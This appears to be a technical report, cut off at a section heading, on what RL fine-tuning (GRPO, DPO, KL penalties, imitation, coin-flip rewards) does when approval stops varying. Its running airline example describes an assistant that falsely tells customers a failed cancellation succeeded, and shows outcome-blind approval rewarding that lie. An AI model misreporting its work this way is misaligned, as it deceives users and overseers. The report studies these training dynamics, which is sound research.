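# What models learn when approval stops depending on their behavior

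## How approval trains a model, and how it can stop carrying information

Companies train AI assistants in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Later, developers give each of the model's own responses a score and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This later stage is a form of reinforcement learning, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from people's judgments.

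The method depends on different responses getting different numbers. If a user thanks the assistant for good and bad work alike, or a grader passes everything, the training software still runs, but the numbers no longer differ between responses. This report examines what then happens to the model's behavior and to whatever values lie behind it.

### Policies and rewards

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model viewed as a set of probabilities over its possible responses is called a policy. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training.

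*τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for assistants that work through software tools, includes an airline assistant that can book, change or cancel flights. Suppose a customer asks it to cancel a booking, and in six rollouts out of ten it cancels the booking and confirms the cancellation. In the other four it sends the wrong reservation number, and the tool returns an error. The assistant tells the customer that the cancellation failed in one of those four rollouts, and that it succeeded in the other three. So the policy puts roughly 60% of its probability on a real cancellation, 10% on an honest report of failure and 30% on a false confirmation. These illustrative proportions are enough to do the arithmetic of training by hand.

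A reward is the number that a response receives. It can come from a user who clicks a thumbs-up, from a grader (a person or another AI model) that reads the response and scores it, or from a program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses a program to check whether the answer is right. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking for the sum of the primes below 20. The program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77, and 0 otherwise. For the airline assistant, a program could check the database to see whether the booking is gone.

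Most requests have no such check, and human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate a response. In the standard method, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The predicted chance that people prefer response i to response j is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)), where r is the score. Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that people prefer the first response, and so do scores of 12 and 11. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert points out that only the differences matter. A reward model that gives every response a 9 is therefore no more informative than one that gives every response a 2.

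### From a score to a change in the model

For each sampled response, the training software computes which direction to move the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) to make that response more likely. It multiplies that direction by the score and takes a small step, so a positive score makes the response more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. The change in the parameters is proportional to score × ∇ log π(response | prompt), where π is the policy and ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase.

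Raw scores work badly here. If rewards are 0 or 1, the update pushes good responses up but never pushes bad ones down, so which responses gain depends heavily on which ones happened to be sampled. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, typically the average score for the same prompt. The result, called the advantage, is how much better a response scored than the baseline. As Lambert explains, a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

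Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way of computing the advantage. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model to solve mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that report), scores them all, and computes for each

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the response's own reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO also limits the size of each step by clipping: once an update has moved a token's probability past a set margin in the favored direction, that token stops contributing.

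Suppose a checker checks only the database. The six real cancellations score 1 and the four failures score 0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each real cancellation has an advantage of +0.82 and each failure −1.22. Training on this reward makes real cancellations more common, but it doesn't favor the honest report of failure over the false confirmation. Both get −1.22 because the checker doesn't check what the assistant told the customer.

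Training on reward moves the model away from where it started, sometimes toward strange text that happens to score well. Many recipes therefore add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward an earlier reference version of itself. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. Training then maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

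The best policy under this objective gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert calls this the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10*. With β = 1, the probability of a response that scores 1 is multiplied by about 2.7 relative to that of a response that scores 0. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

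Lambert lists recent recipes for agents that leave out the penalty, including those behind the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models. Leaving it out matters more when rewards stop varying, because the penalty does not depend on anyone's approval and would still constrain the model when approval carries no information.

Entropy measures how varied the model's responses to the same prompt are, and is calculated as −Σ p log p over the possible responses. Counting only the three outcomes of the booking request, probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30% give an entropy of 0.90, where the maximum for three outcomes is 1.10. A policy with 98% on real cancellations and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.11. In about four out of five groups sampled from that second policy, all ten rollouts would be real cancellations, and even the most careful checker would give them identical scores. Researchers call a group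 of responses to one prompt that all received the same reward a zero-variance group. So a reward can stop varying because the rater doesn't distinguish between different responses, or because the policy produces little variety.

### Imitation and pairs

Developers can also use approval without computing advantages, commonly by having the model imitate approved responses. The model answers many prompts, a reward model or some other judge scores the answers, and the developers keep the best and train the model to reproduce them, as they would with text written by people. *DeepSeekMath* describes this method and GRPO in a single framework and notes that, unlike GRPO, imitation reinforces every accepted answer equally and never penalizes a rejected one. The judge's approval affects training only through which answers are kept, so if the judge accepts everything, the model trains on an unfiltered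 sample of its own output.

To test whether the choice of answers carries information, Lambert suggests running the same training twice, once on the highest-scoring answers and once on answers picked at random. If the first run does no better than the second, the scores provide no useful information on those prompts.

The other method learns from pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model. Because only the gap between the two matters, Lambert explains, both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected response's falls further, and the lost probability may go to responses that nobody rated. If every response gets a thumbs-up, DPO has no rejected responses to learn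 from. Someone then has to choose which response in each pair to prefer, and the model will learn from those choices.

### Four ways for approval to lose its information

In the booking example, "uninformative" feedback can mean at least four different things. To tell them apart, suppose five of the six real cancellations come with a friendly confirmation and the sixth with only "Done." The table gives the GRPO advantage of each kind of rollout, with the database checker for comparison.

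| Rollout (number in ten) | Database checker | Constant | Random | Near-constant | Blind to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cancellation, friendly message (5) | +0.82 | 0 | +1 or −1 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Real cancellation, "Done." (1) | +0.82 | 0 | +1 or −1 | −3 | +0.33 |
| Failure, honestly reported (1) | −1.22 | 0 | +1 or −1 | +0.33 | −3 |
| Failure, reported as success (3) | −1.22 | 0 | +1 or −1 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

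Feedback is constant when every response gets the same score. If the customer clicks thumbs-up ten times out of ten, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The score then carries no information about whether the booking still exists, or about anything else. A short proof shows that the basic update averages to zero in this case, with or without a baseline. Whether the policy stays the same or drifts is still an open question, because real training has other components, such as the KL penalty, and an imitation recipe keeps training the model even when all scores are equal. Drift here means change in the policy that no difference in reward has caused.

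With random feedback, the scores vary but are independent of the response. Suppose a coin decides each score and lands heads five times in ten. Five rollouts get +1 and five get −1, and two of the three false confirmations may be among those that get +1. In the next group, false confirmations may get −1 instead. These scores carry as little information about the booking as constant scores do, but the software still takes a full-sized step each time. For the basic update, these steps cancel out on average. It is less clear whether they cancel in practice, with clipping and a finite number of steps, or whether the model could end up better at its task than it started.

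Near-constant feedback gives almost all responses the same high score, and the few differences may reflect something other than quality. Such feedback can arise at saturation, when average reward is close to its maximum and hardly varies between responses, or from a lenient grader, which passes many responses that should fail. Suppose a reward model gives nine of the rollouts 1.0 and gives "Done." 0.9 for being curt. The mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation 0.03, so the curt but real cancellation gets an advantage of −3, a larger penalty than the database checker gave any failure. If the reward model had given "Done." a zero, the advantage would still have been −3, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the gap. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO that skips the division, which would make the advantage for the 0.9 score only −0.09. The score in this example does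 carry information, but about politeness, so a model trained on it might learn to be friendlier and perhaps nothing else.

Feedback is blind to the outcome when the rater cannot see whether the assistant succeeded. Customers are usually in this position. In *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, the simulated customer sees the assistant's messages but not its interactions with the booking system. Such a customer approves all nine confirmations, true and false, and gives a thumbs-down to the one rollout that admits the failure. The three false confirmations get the same advantage as the real cancellations, while the honest report gets −3. Imitating the approved responses does no better. Three of the nine are false, so a model that copied them in proportion would go from 30% false confirmations to 33%, and from 10% honest reports to none.

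Strictly speaking, I would still call such feedback informative, because it shows what pleases a customer who has not yet checked. That customer may discover the truth at the airport, long after leaving the thumbs-up. The feedback can also stop varying, because once the assistant no longer admits failures, every rollout contains a confirmation and every customer approves. A learner here needs what *Learning through Discernment* (2026) calls discernment, the ability to tell a clear, informed verdict on the result from a reaction that is merely polite, vague or uninformed.

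These cases need different kinds of evidence. The mathematics of the update rules can show when a constant reward leaves the policy unchanged and which other terms might change it. Controlled experiments can test whether a model trained on coin flips drifts or improves, and what a model learns when the last differences in score are tiny or irrelevant. Long simulations can test whether small errors of judgment compound when each night's training builds on the night before. Records from deployed assistants can show how closely real users' approval resembles any of the four cases. For values, the question is what happens to those the feedback never tests. If no customer ever finds out about the false confirmations, an assistant's earlier training in honesty might persist, weaken or be replaced by something else.

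## Theory: what the update rules do when every response is approved

Suppose every customer of the airline assistant clicks thumbs-up on every response, so that each response earns the same reward c. This is the easiest of the four cases to analyze, and we can predict the effect of training from the update rules alone. Depending on the training recipe, the model may stay unchanged, drift at random, return to its reference version or slowly lose variety in its responses.

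### On average, constant approval cancels

For one sampled response y, the basic update is proportional to c × ∇ log π(y). To get the average update, weight each one by the probability π(y) of sampling that response, and add them up over all possible responses:

Σ π(y) × c × ∇ log π(y) = c × Σ ∇π(y) = c × ∇(Σ π(y)) = c × ∇1 = 0

The first step works because ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y) divided by π(y), so the probabilities cancel. The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. A policy can make one response more likely only by making others less likely, which doesn't change the expected reward if all responses earn the same reward.

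The average update is zero whatever the size or sign of c, so it doesn't matter whether every response gets warm thanks, faint praise or a complaint. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason, since it amounts to adding a constant reward. Random feedback also gives an average update of zero if the score is independent of the response, because the average score takes the place of c.

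### A single sample does not cancel

Training software updates on a sample of responses instead of computing that average. Suppose a customer likes two confirmations equally, the friendly message (A) and "Done." (B), and the policy gives each a probability of 50%. If a single parameter θ controls the choice, so that the probability of A is p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), then ∇ log π is 1 − p for A and −p for B.

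With θ = 0, a reward of 1, a step size of 0.4 and no baseline, sampling A raises θ by 0.2 and sampling B lowers it by 0.2. In both cases, the probability of the sampled response rises from 50% to 55%.

Suppose it was A. On the next step, the policy samples A 55% of the time, and θ then rises by 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. It samples B 45% of the time, and θ then falls by 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. The more likely response moves θ less, and the two effects balance exactly because 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.45 × 0.22. So θ takes a random walk, with no tendency to move in either direction. After 25 steps, a typical run is about 1 unit from where it started, which puts the probability of A near 73% or near 27%, so two assistants that receive the same constant approval could end up favoring opposite responses.

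Averaging each update over many samples shortens the steps of this walk, and subtracting a baseline equal to c stops it. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond variance reduction* that a baseline does more than reduce noise. When the score minus the baseline is positive, the update makes the policy more likely to repeat what it just did, which they call committal behavior. When the difference is negative, the update pushes the policy away from what it just did, and the policy stays varied for longer. Two baselines can differ in this way even if they give the same average update and the same variance.

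How fully the policy can commit to one response depends on the type of gradient. With the plain gradient of the example, if A comes up t times in a row, the probability of B falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. That is slow enough that B is certain to come up eventually, so the walk can spend a long time near an extreme but never stays there permanently. The natural policy gradient, a variant, rescales each step by how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. In the example, sampling A would then raise θ by 0.4/p, which is never less than 0.4. If A keeps coming up, the probability of B falls exponentially, and there is a real chance that the policy never samples B again. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this difference with the committal rate, which is how quickly the total probability of all other actions shrinks if the sampler keeps drawing the same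 one.

Chung and colleagues proved that such a lock-in can happen even when the rewards are informative. They studied a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, using the natural gradient and a fixed baseline below zero. A baseline of −1, for instance, turns the scores into 2 and 1, so both actions get approval. The policy then has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. In simulations of 100 runs with that baseline, 5%, 14% or 22% of the runs ended on the worse action, depending on the step size. This setting is far simpler than a language model, and Chung and colleagues proved a more favorable result for the plain gradient. Still, the natural-gradient result shows that a learner without a good baseline can fail to learn which response is better if every response gets a positive score.

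### GRPO: equal scores, no update

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward as a baseline, so when every response gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. Many implementations also add a small constant, ε, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual training charts do not reveal the problem, because loss and accuracy look stable even though the updates no longer have any effect.

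*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves the stronger result that when every response in a group is approved, the entire reward-driven part of the GRPO objective is zero for any parameter values. This holds even with clipping or several steps on the same group, so any update to the model must come from other terms.

If the recipe has a KL penalty, that term now acts alone. The factor e^(r/β) in the reward-tilted reference is the same for every response, so rescaling removes it and leaves only the reference model. Suppose the reference version of the booking assistant makes 60% real cancellations, 10% honest reports of failure and 30% false confirmations. Training against the database checker has since raised real cancellations to 98%. If the developers replace the checker with customers who approve of everything, the KL penalty would slowly pull the assistant back toward the reference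 model's rates.

Some recipes also include an entropy bonus, which favors varied output. If the bonus is as strong as the KL penalty, the model settles at probabilities proportional to the square roots of the reference probabilities, which gives about 47% real cancellations, 19% honest reports and 33% false confirmations. Without the KL penalty or the entropy bonus, a zero-variance group contributes nothing to the update. Hu and colleagues trained with both coefficients at zero.

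The effect of equal scores depends on why they are equal. If the database checker is still in place and gives ten identical scores because the assistant has become reliable, the KL penalty again acts alone on that group. But as the KL penalty brings failures back, the checker starts to give them lower scores, and the policy settles where the two effects balance. A rater that approves of everything scores failures the same as successes, so nothing offsets the KL penalty.

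Unanimous groups, in which every response gets the same reward, are common even with an accurate checker. A policy that succeeds with probability p produces a unanimous group of size G with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, that is 66% at a success rate of 95%, and 92% at a success rate of 99%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to the solve rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 215,608 mathematics problems. It estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, either all right or all wrong, as would 17% of groups of 64. In the paper's simulation of training on 6,000 such prompts, the unanimous share rose toward 100% as the simulated policies mastered the prompts, so successful training left fewer groups that provided a training signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups, while methods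 such as the one in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) try to reuse them.

### Imitation: approving everything amounts to resampling

Training a model to imitate one of its own responses raises the log probability of that response, just as the basic update does with a reward of 1 and no baseline. If the judge accepts every response, imitation therefore causes the same random walk, usually a stronger one, because developers train on the same sample until the model fits it well.

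In the extreme case, training draws N responses to a prompt and refits the model until its probabilities match the proportions in the sample. Suppose N is 20 and the current share of false confirmations, p, is 30%. The sample will contain six false confirmations on average, but anything from four to eight would be unremarkable. The new share, p′, is the share in the sample. On average p′ equals p, so the update has no systematic tendency to make false confirmations more or less common.

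Variety does change on average. A convenient measure is p(1 − p), which is half the chance that two random responses differ in this respect. Since p′ has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N,

average of p′(1 − p′) = p − p² − p(1 − p)/N = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/N)

With N = 20, each round keeps 95% of the variety on average, so about half of it is gone after 14 rounds (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49). The same arithmetic describes genetic drift in a small population. The drift ends when one kind of response has taken over completely. Because each kind's average share stays the same, false confirmations have a 30% chance of taking over, equal to their starting share, and otherwise they disappear. Honest reports of failure start at 10%, so they have a 12% chance of vanishing in the first round (0.9^20). In this idealized model, a response that has vanished never returns.

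Whether any of this matters depends on N. Variety halves in about 0.7 × N rounds, so with 10,000 samples halving would take about 7,000 rounds, more than anyone would run. It isn't obvious which N applies to a language model. A habit that shows up across thousands of prompts is sampled thousands of times, while the phrasing of one rare kind of answer may be sampled only a few times. A network also never matches a sample exactly, and it leaves some probability on responses the sample missed.

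Sampling at a low temperature is a separate cause of narrowing, and a larger sample does not prevent it. Temperature sharpens or flattens the response probabilities during sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, a policy split 60–40 between two responses produces them about 64–36. If the model learns the sampled proportions in each round, the more likely response reaches 92% after five rounds. This drift is not due to chance, and it always favors the response that started ahead.

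### Near saturation, small differences become large advantages

Feedback is rarely perfectly constant. When almost every response gets the same high score, GRPO divides by a small standard deviation, which magnifies the few differences that remain.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the share of successes in the group, s. As *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows, each success gets +√((1 − s)/s) and each failure gets −√(s/(1 − s)). With 15 successes in 16 responses, the advantages are +0.26 and −3.87. Some software divides by a slightly larger version of the standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) also uses, giving +0.25 and −3.75.

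Bay and Yearick derived an exact formula showing that an advantage of −3.87 does not mean the group as a whole has an outsized influence. For a mixed group, the GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the rewards times a contrast, which is the average gradient direction of the successes minus that of the failures. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier would be the standard deviation squared.

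| Successes in 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

So a group with one failure counts about half as much as an evenly split group, and it would count about a quarter as much without the division.

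The length of the step also depends on the contrast, which can be longer when one side of it is a single response. If the 16 gradient directions were perpendicular and equally long, the longer contrast would exactly offset the smaller multiplier. The group with one failure would then move the model as far as the evenly split group, in a direction that depends almost entirely on the failed response. This is useful if the checker was right about that response, but if it was wrong, the model takes a full-sized step away from a good answer.

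Scores from a reward model are worse in this respect because they are almost never exactly equal. Four responses with scores of 0.981, 0.982, 0.983 and 0.984 have a mean of 0.9825 and a standard deviation of about 0.0011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same advantages. The constant ε does not prevent this. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) sets it to 0.000001, which makes no real difference until the scores agree to about six decimal places.

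Whether this does harm depends on whether score differences of a thousandth of a point reflect quality or noise. Suppose each score is the sum of a quality term and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Early in training, the standard deviation of quality across responses is about 0.2, so the noise is negligible. If it shrinks to 0.0005 near saturation, noise accounts for four-fifths of the variance in the advantages, but the division keeps the advantages as large as before. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyzes the problem in these terms. In its experiments with a reward model, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division had little effect.

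Noise tends to cancel over many steps, but a small, consistent bias adds up. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) described this in *Pref-GRPO* for image generators, where reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar pictures. During training, the scores kept rising while the pictures got worse. One reward model led to unnaturally dark images and another to oversaturated colors. They call the cause an illusory advantage, and they replaced the scores with the share of pairwise comparisons that each image wins. This works only if the comparisons are more reliable than the scores, since even nearly identical images will produce winners and losers.

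The same mechanism can let a minor part of the reward determine the update. Developers often add a bonus to the main score, with a small coefficient to keep it minor. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* shows that when the main scores are all the same, the normalized advantages come entirely from the bonus and have their usual spread. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in agents that received a small extra reward for predictions. The division in the normalization canceled the small coefficient, the agents ended up with advantages of ±5 to ±9, and their behavior collapsed into whatever increased the prediction reward. Those agents began by failing every task, so their main reward was constant at its minimum, but the arithmetic is the same when every response is approved and the reward is constant at its maximum.

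*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studied a case closer to human approval, training a model to recommend items with a reward equal to the share of people who had named the recommended item. If one list in a group contains an item that only one person out of 40 named, and the other lists contain no items that anyone named, the first list gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named its item. One such training run collapsed after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence from the reference model jumped from 0.6 to 47. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so the amplification is a risk but doesn't always ruin training.

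*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* defends the division, arguing that it works as an adaptive step size, which helps because some prompts call for larger steps than others. Experiments on synthetic tasks and grade-school mathematics problems support this, but in those tasks a difference in score almost always means a difference in correctness. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because the division helps when small differences in score are reliable and does harm when they aren't. Under near-constant approval from users or a reward model, there is little reason to expect small differences to be reliable.

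### A reward that hardly varies teaches slowly

Without the division, a reward that hardly varies produces hardly any average update. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, made this precise. For rewards between −1 and 1, they proved that

size of the average gradient for a prompt ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

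Here L is the length of the response in tokens, and γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the model's raw outputs. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. Intuitively, this is because any constant part of the reward cancels, as shown above, so only departures from the mean can change the policy.

The bound does not depend on the average reward, so a prompt on which the model always fails is as hard to learn from as one on which every customer is satisfied. If customers approve of 99.9% of the assistant's confirmations, whether true or false, the remaining complaints provide a very weak training signal, even if they are justified.

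Reinforcement learning can fail even when it doesn't depend on sampling a rare informative response. Razin and colleagues tested this with small networks on classification tasks, where they could compute the average gradient exactly by checking the reward of every possible label. They first trained the networks to spread their probability over several labels, then rewarded only one. On examples where the networks had never learned to give the rewarded label, reinforcement learning with exact gradients could not reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even when those examples started from a fairly high reward. Ordinary supervised training on the correct label succeeded quickly.

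In a simplified linear model, the time to learn provably grows at least like 1/(standard deviation of the reward)² for reinforcement learning, but only like the logarithm of 1/(standard deviation) for supervised training. Ignoring constant factors, a standard deviation of 0.01 means about 10,000 steps for reinforcement learning and about 5 for supervised training. So when nearly every response is approved, a few explicit corrections may teach a model more than a very large number of thumbs-up clicks with a rare thumbs-down.

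The theorem's guarantee of small steps does not extend to GRPO. GRPO divides the update by the standard deviation, so the bound grows as the standard deviation shrinks.

### Many policies earn a perfect score

A weak gradient would matter less if the policies with the highest reward were all good ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains why a reward of 0 or 1 cannot ensure this. Whenever at least two responses score 1, infinitely many policies get a perfect average. A policy that gives the same acceptable response every time gets the same average reward as one that spreads its probability over all the acceptable responses.

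The customers who approve of every confirmation and complain only when the assistant admits failure give a perfect score to an assistant that cancels every booking. They give the same score to one that cancels nothing but always claims it did. If customers approve of everything, every possible policy is optimal.

A KL penalty selects one of the tied policies. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to the responses that score 1, with their relative probabilities unchanged. For the booking assistant, copying the approved responses in proportion to their frequency would produce the same policy, with 33% false confirmations and no honest reports of failure. Whether the confirmations are honest then depends entirely on the reference model.

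Real networks may be unable to represent the filtered model, and training can then concentrate probability on a few responses, as it did in Dymetman's toy example. The example has 27 possible three-symbol sequences, and the nine whose first and last symbols match score 1. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. It put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol when β was 0.2, and 97% on one sequence when β was 0.1. Less concentrated policies much closer to the filtered model were available, but they scored lower. Dymetman computed all the gradients exactly, so sampling noise did not contribute to the collapse.

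This pressure to narrow arises when some responses score 0 and others score 1, so it acts before the model reaches a perfect score. Under constant approval it disappears, because the target is then the reference model itself, which the network can represent. But a model may already have lost much of its variety by the time its scores stop varying, and without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, nothing in the objective would restore it.

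### Where real training departs from the derivations

The derivations treat each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. A zero-variance group adds nothing to the update, but other groups in the same batch still change the model, including how it responds to the zero-variance group's prompt. If customers approve of every answer about cancellations and complain about some answers on refunds, the complaints will also change how the assistant talks about cancellations, and no one can tell from the feedback whether that change is an improvement.

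The baseline can also come from outside the group. PPO, an older method, compares each response's score with the prediction of a separately trained network. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) mixes the group's mean with a running average from similar prompts, so that unanimous groups still produce an update. If that average is 0.7 and every response now scores 1, every response gets a positive advantage, and the self-reinforcing walk from the two-response example returns until the average catches up. This may be useful when a model has just begun to solve hard problems, but if scores rose because the grader became more generous, the update reinforces whatever the model happens to be doing.

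Most developers use the Adam optimizer, which divides each step by a running measure of how large recent gradients have been. Razin and colleagues note that this does not help prompts with little variation in reward, because Adam rescales the whole batch and the other prompts still contribute most of the gradient. If users approve of nearly everything on every prompt, however, no prompt produces a large gradient, so Adam would enlarge whatever is left, including noise and small biases in the scores.

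Finally, the cancellation result assumes that the responses come from the current policy. But developers usually take several steps on one batch, so the later steps use responses from a slightly older policy, and GRPO clips the updates. Bay and Yearick leave both effects out of their formula. Neither effect can create an update when all the advantages are zero. With coin-flip scores, the advantages are not zero, and the updates cancel only if clipping reduces the upward and downward updates equally.

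## Experiments with coin-flip rewards: why some models still improve

If a coin flip decides every score, the basic update averages to zero, so training should make a model neither better nor worse on average. In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported an experiment that seemed to contradict this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, with coin-flip scores, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 29.1 points when the scores came from a program that checked the answers.

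Other researchers have since tried to explain the gain by memorized answers, misleading measurements, the strength of the starting model and luck.

### The original result

Shao and colleagues used GRPO throughout and changed only the reward. The model started at 49.4%.

| Reward | A response scores 1 if | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer is right | +29.1 |
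| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | it matches that most common answer, on problems where the answer is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | +21.4 |
| Format only | it puts something in a box marked as the final answer | +13.8 |

Of these rewards, only the coin flip is random. The format reward depends on how a response presents its answer, and the wrong-answer reward depends on which answer it gives. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers are close to the right one, so matching them still requires mostly sound reasoning.

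The model gained 15 to 20 points whether each response had a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward, though at different speeds. With a 0.1% chance, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no reward and cause no update. In most of the others, only one response is rewarded, and it gets an advantage of +3.87. With a 0% chance, the feedback was constant and the model did not change, as the theory predicts.

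The effect depended heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues tested eight more models, including general-purpose Qwen models, Meta's Llama models and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Both general-purpose Qwen models improved under every non-random reward but benefited less from the random one, especially the smaller model. The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random, format-only and wrong-answer rewards.

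One difference between the models was that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so 65% of the time, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28%. Under coin-flip rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. This estimate assumes that the model used code on problems of average difficulty, which may not be true.

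A test without any training supports the explanation. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. So whether a push toward code helps or harms a model depends on how well it reasons in code.

Shao and colleagues attributed the tendency of coin-flip rewards to reinforce a model's existing habits to clipping. With the usual margin of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping never limits the increase from a favorable flip. An unfavorable flip stops having an effect once the probability has fallen to 0.72. For a token that starts at 0.1, the limits are 0.12 and 0.08, and both can take effect. The upward and downward updates therefore don't cancel exactly,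 and the imbalance favors tokens that the model was already likely to produce.

To test whether clipping caused the gains, Shao and colleagues switched it off. They also ran versions that took only one step per batch, so that clipping never took effect. Over 650 steps, none of these changes gave a reliable gain, whereas the clipped run gained about 21 points. Some unclipped runs did improve, but apparently by chance. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, they make clipping the main explanation, and they now state that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

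### Memorized answers

Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test. MATH-500 is public, so the problems and their solutions may have been in the internet text used to train the model. Random rewards might then make it more likely to recall an answer without making it better at mathematics.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues made this case in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They repeated the training with rewards given by coin flip, for every wrong answer, or for matching the model's own common wrong answers. They then tested the models on RandomCalculation, which generates new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. According to the summary in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), correct rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

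The original data contain a similar hint. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, coin-flip rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the models' training data ended, the various uninformative rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, clearly less than correct rewards did.

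Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the recalled answers inside the model. They tracked perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong-answer rewards, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose, which suggests that training damaged these models generally without producing any recall.

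They then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer. Copying the activity of the feed-forward parts recovered much of the improved accuracy up to layers 18–20, but the recovery dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18–20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. Scaling particular neurons in these layers up or down strengthened or weakened the effect.

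This is good evidence that recall contributes to the gains on MATH-500, but weaker evidence about coin flips, because the perplexity results come from wrong-answer rewards. The study also treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. In a separate test that avoids this problem, the models saw only the beginning of a benchmark question. Qwen could often complete the question and answer it, while Llama and OLMo could not.

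Recall does not explain all of the improvement, either. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as an uncontaminated control, and it rose on the same questions whether rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They tentatively attribute this to better formatting and existing ability. Shao and colleagues had also found that Qwen stayed accurate on familiar problems when the numbers were changed, which it could not do by recalling stored answers alone.

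### A starting score that was too low

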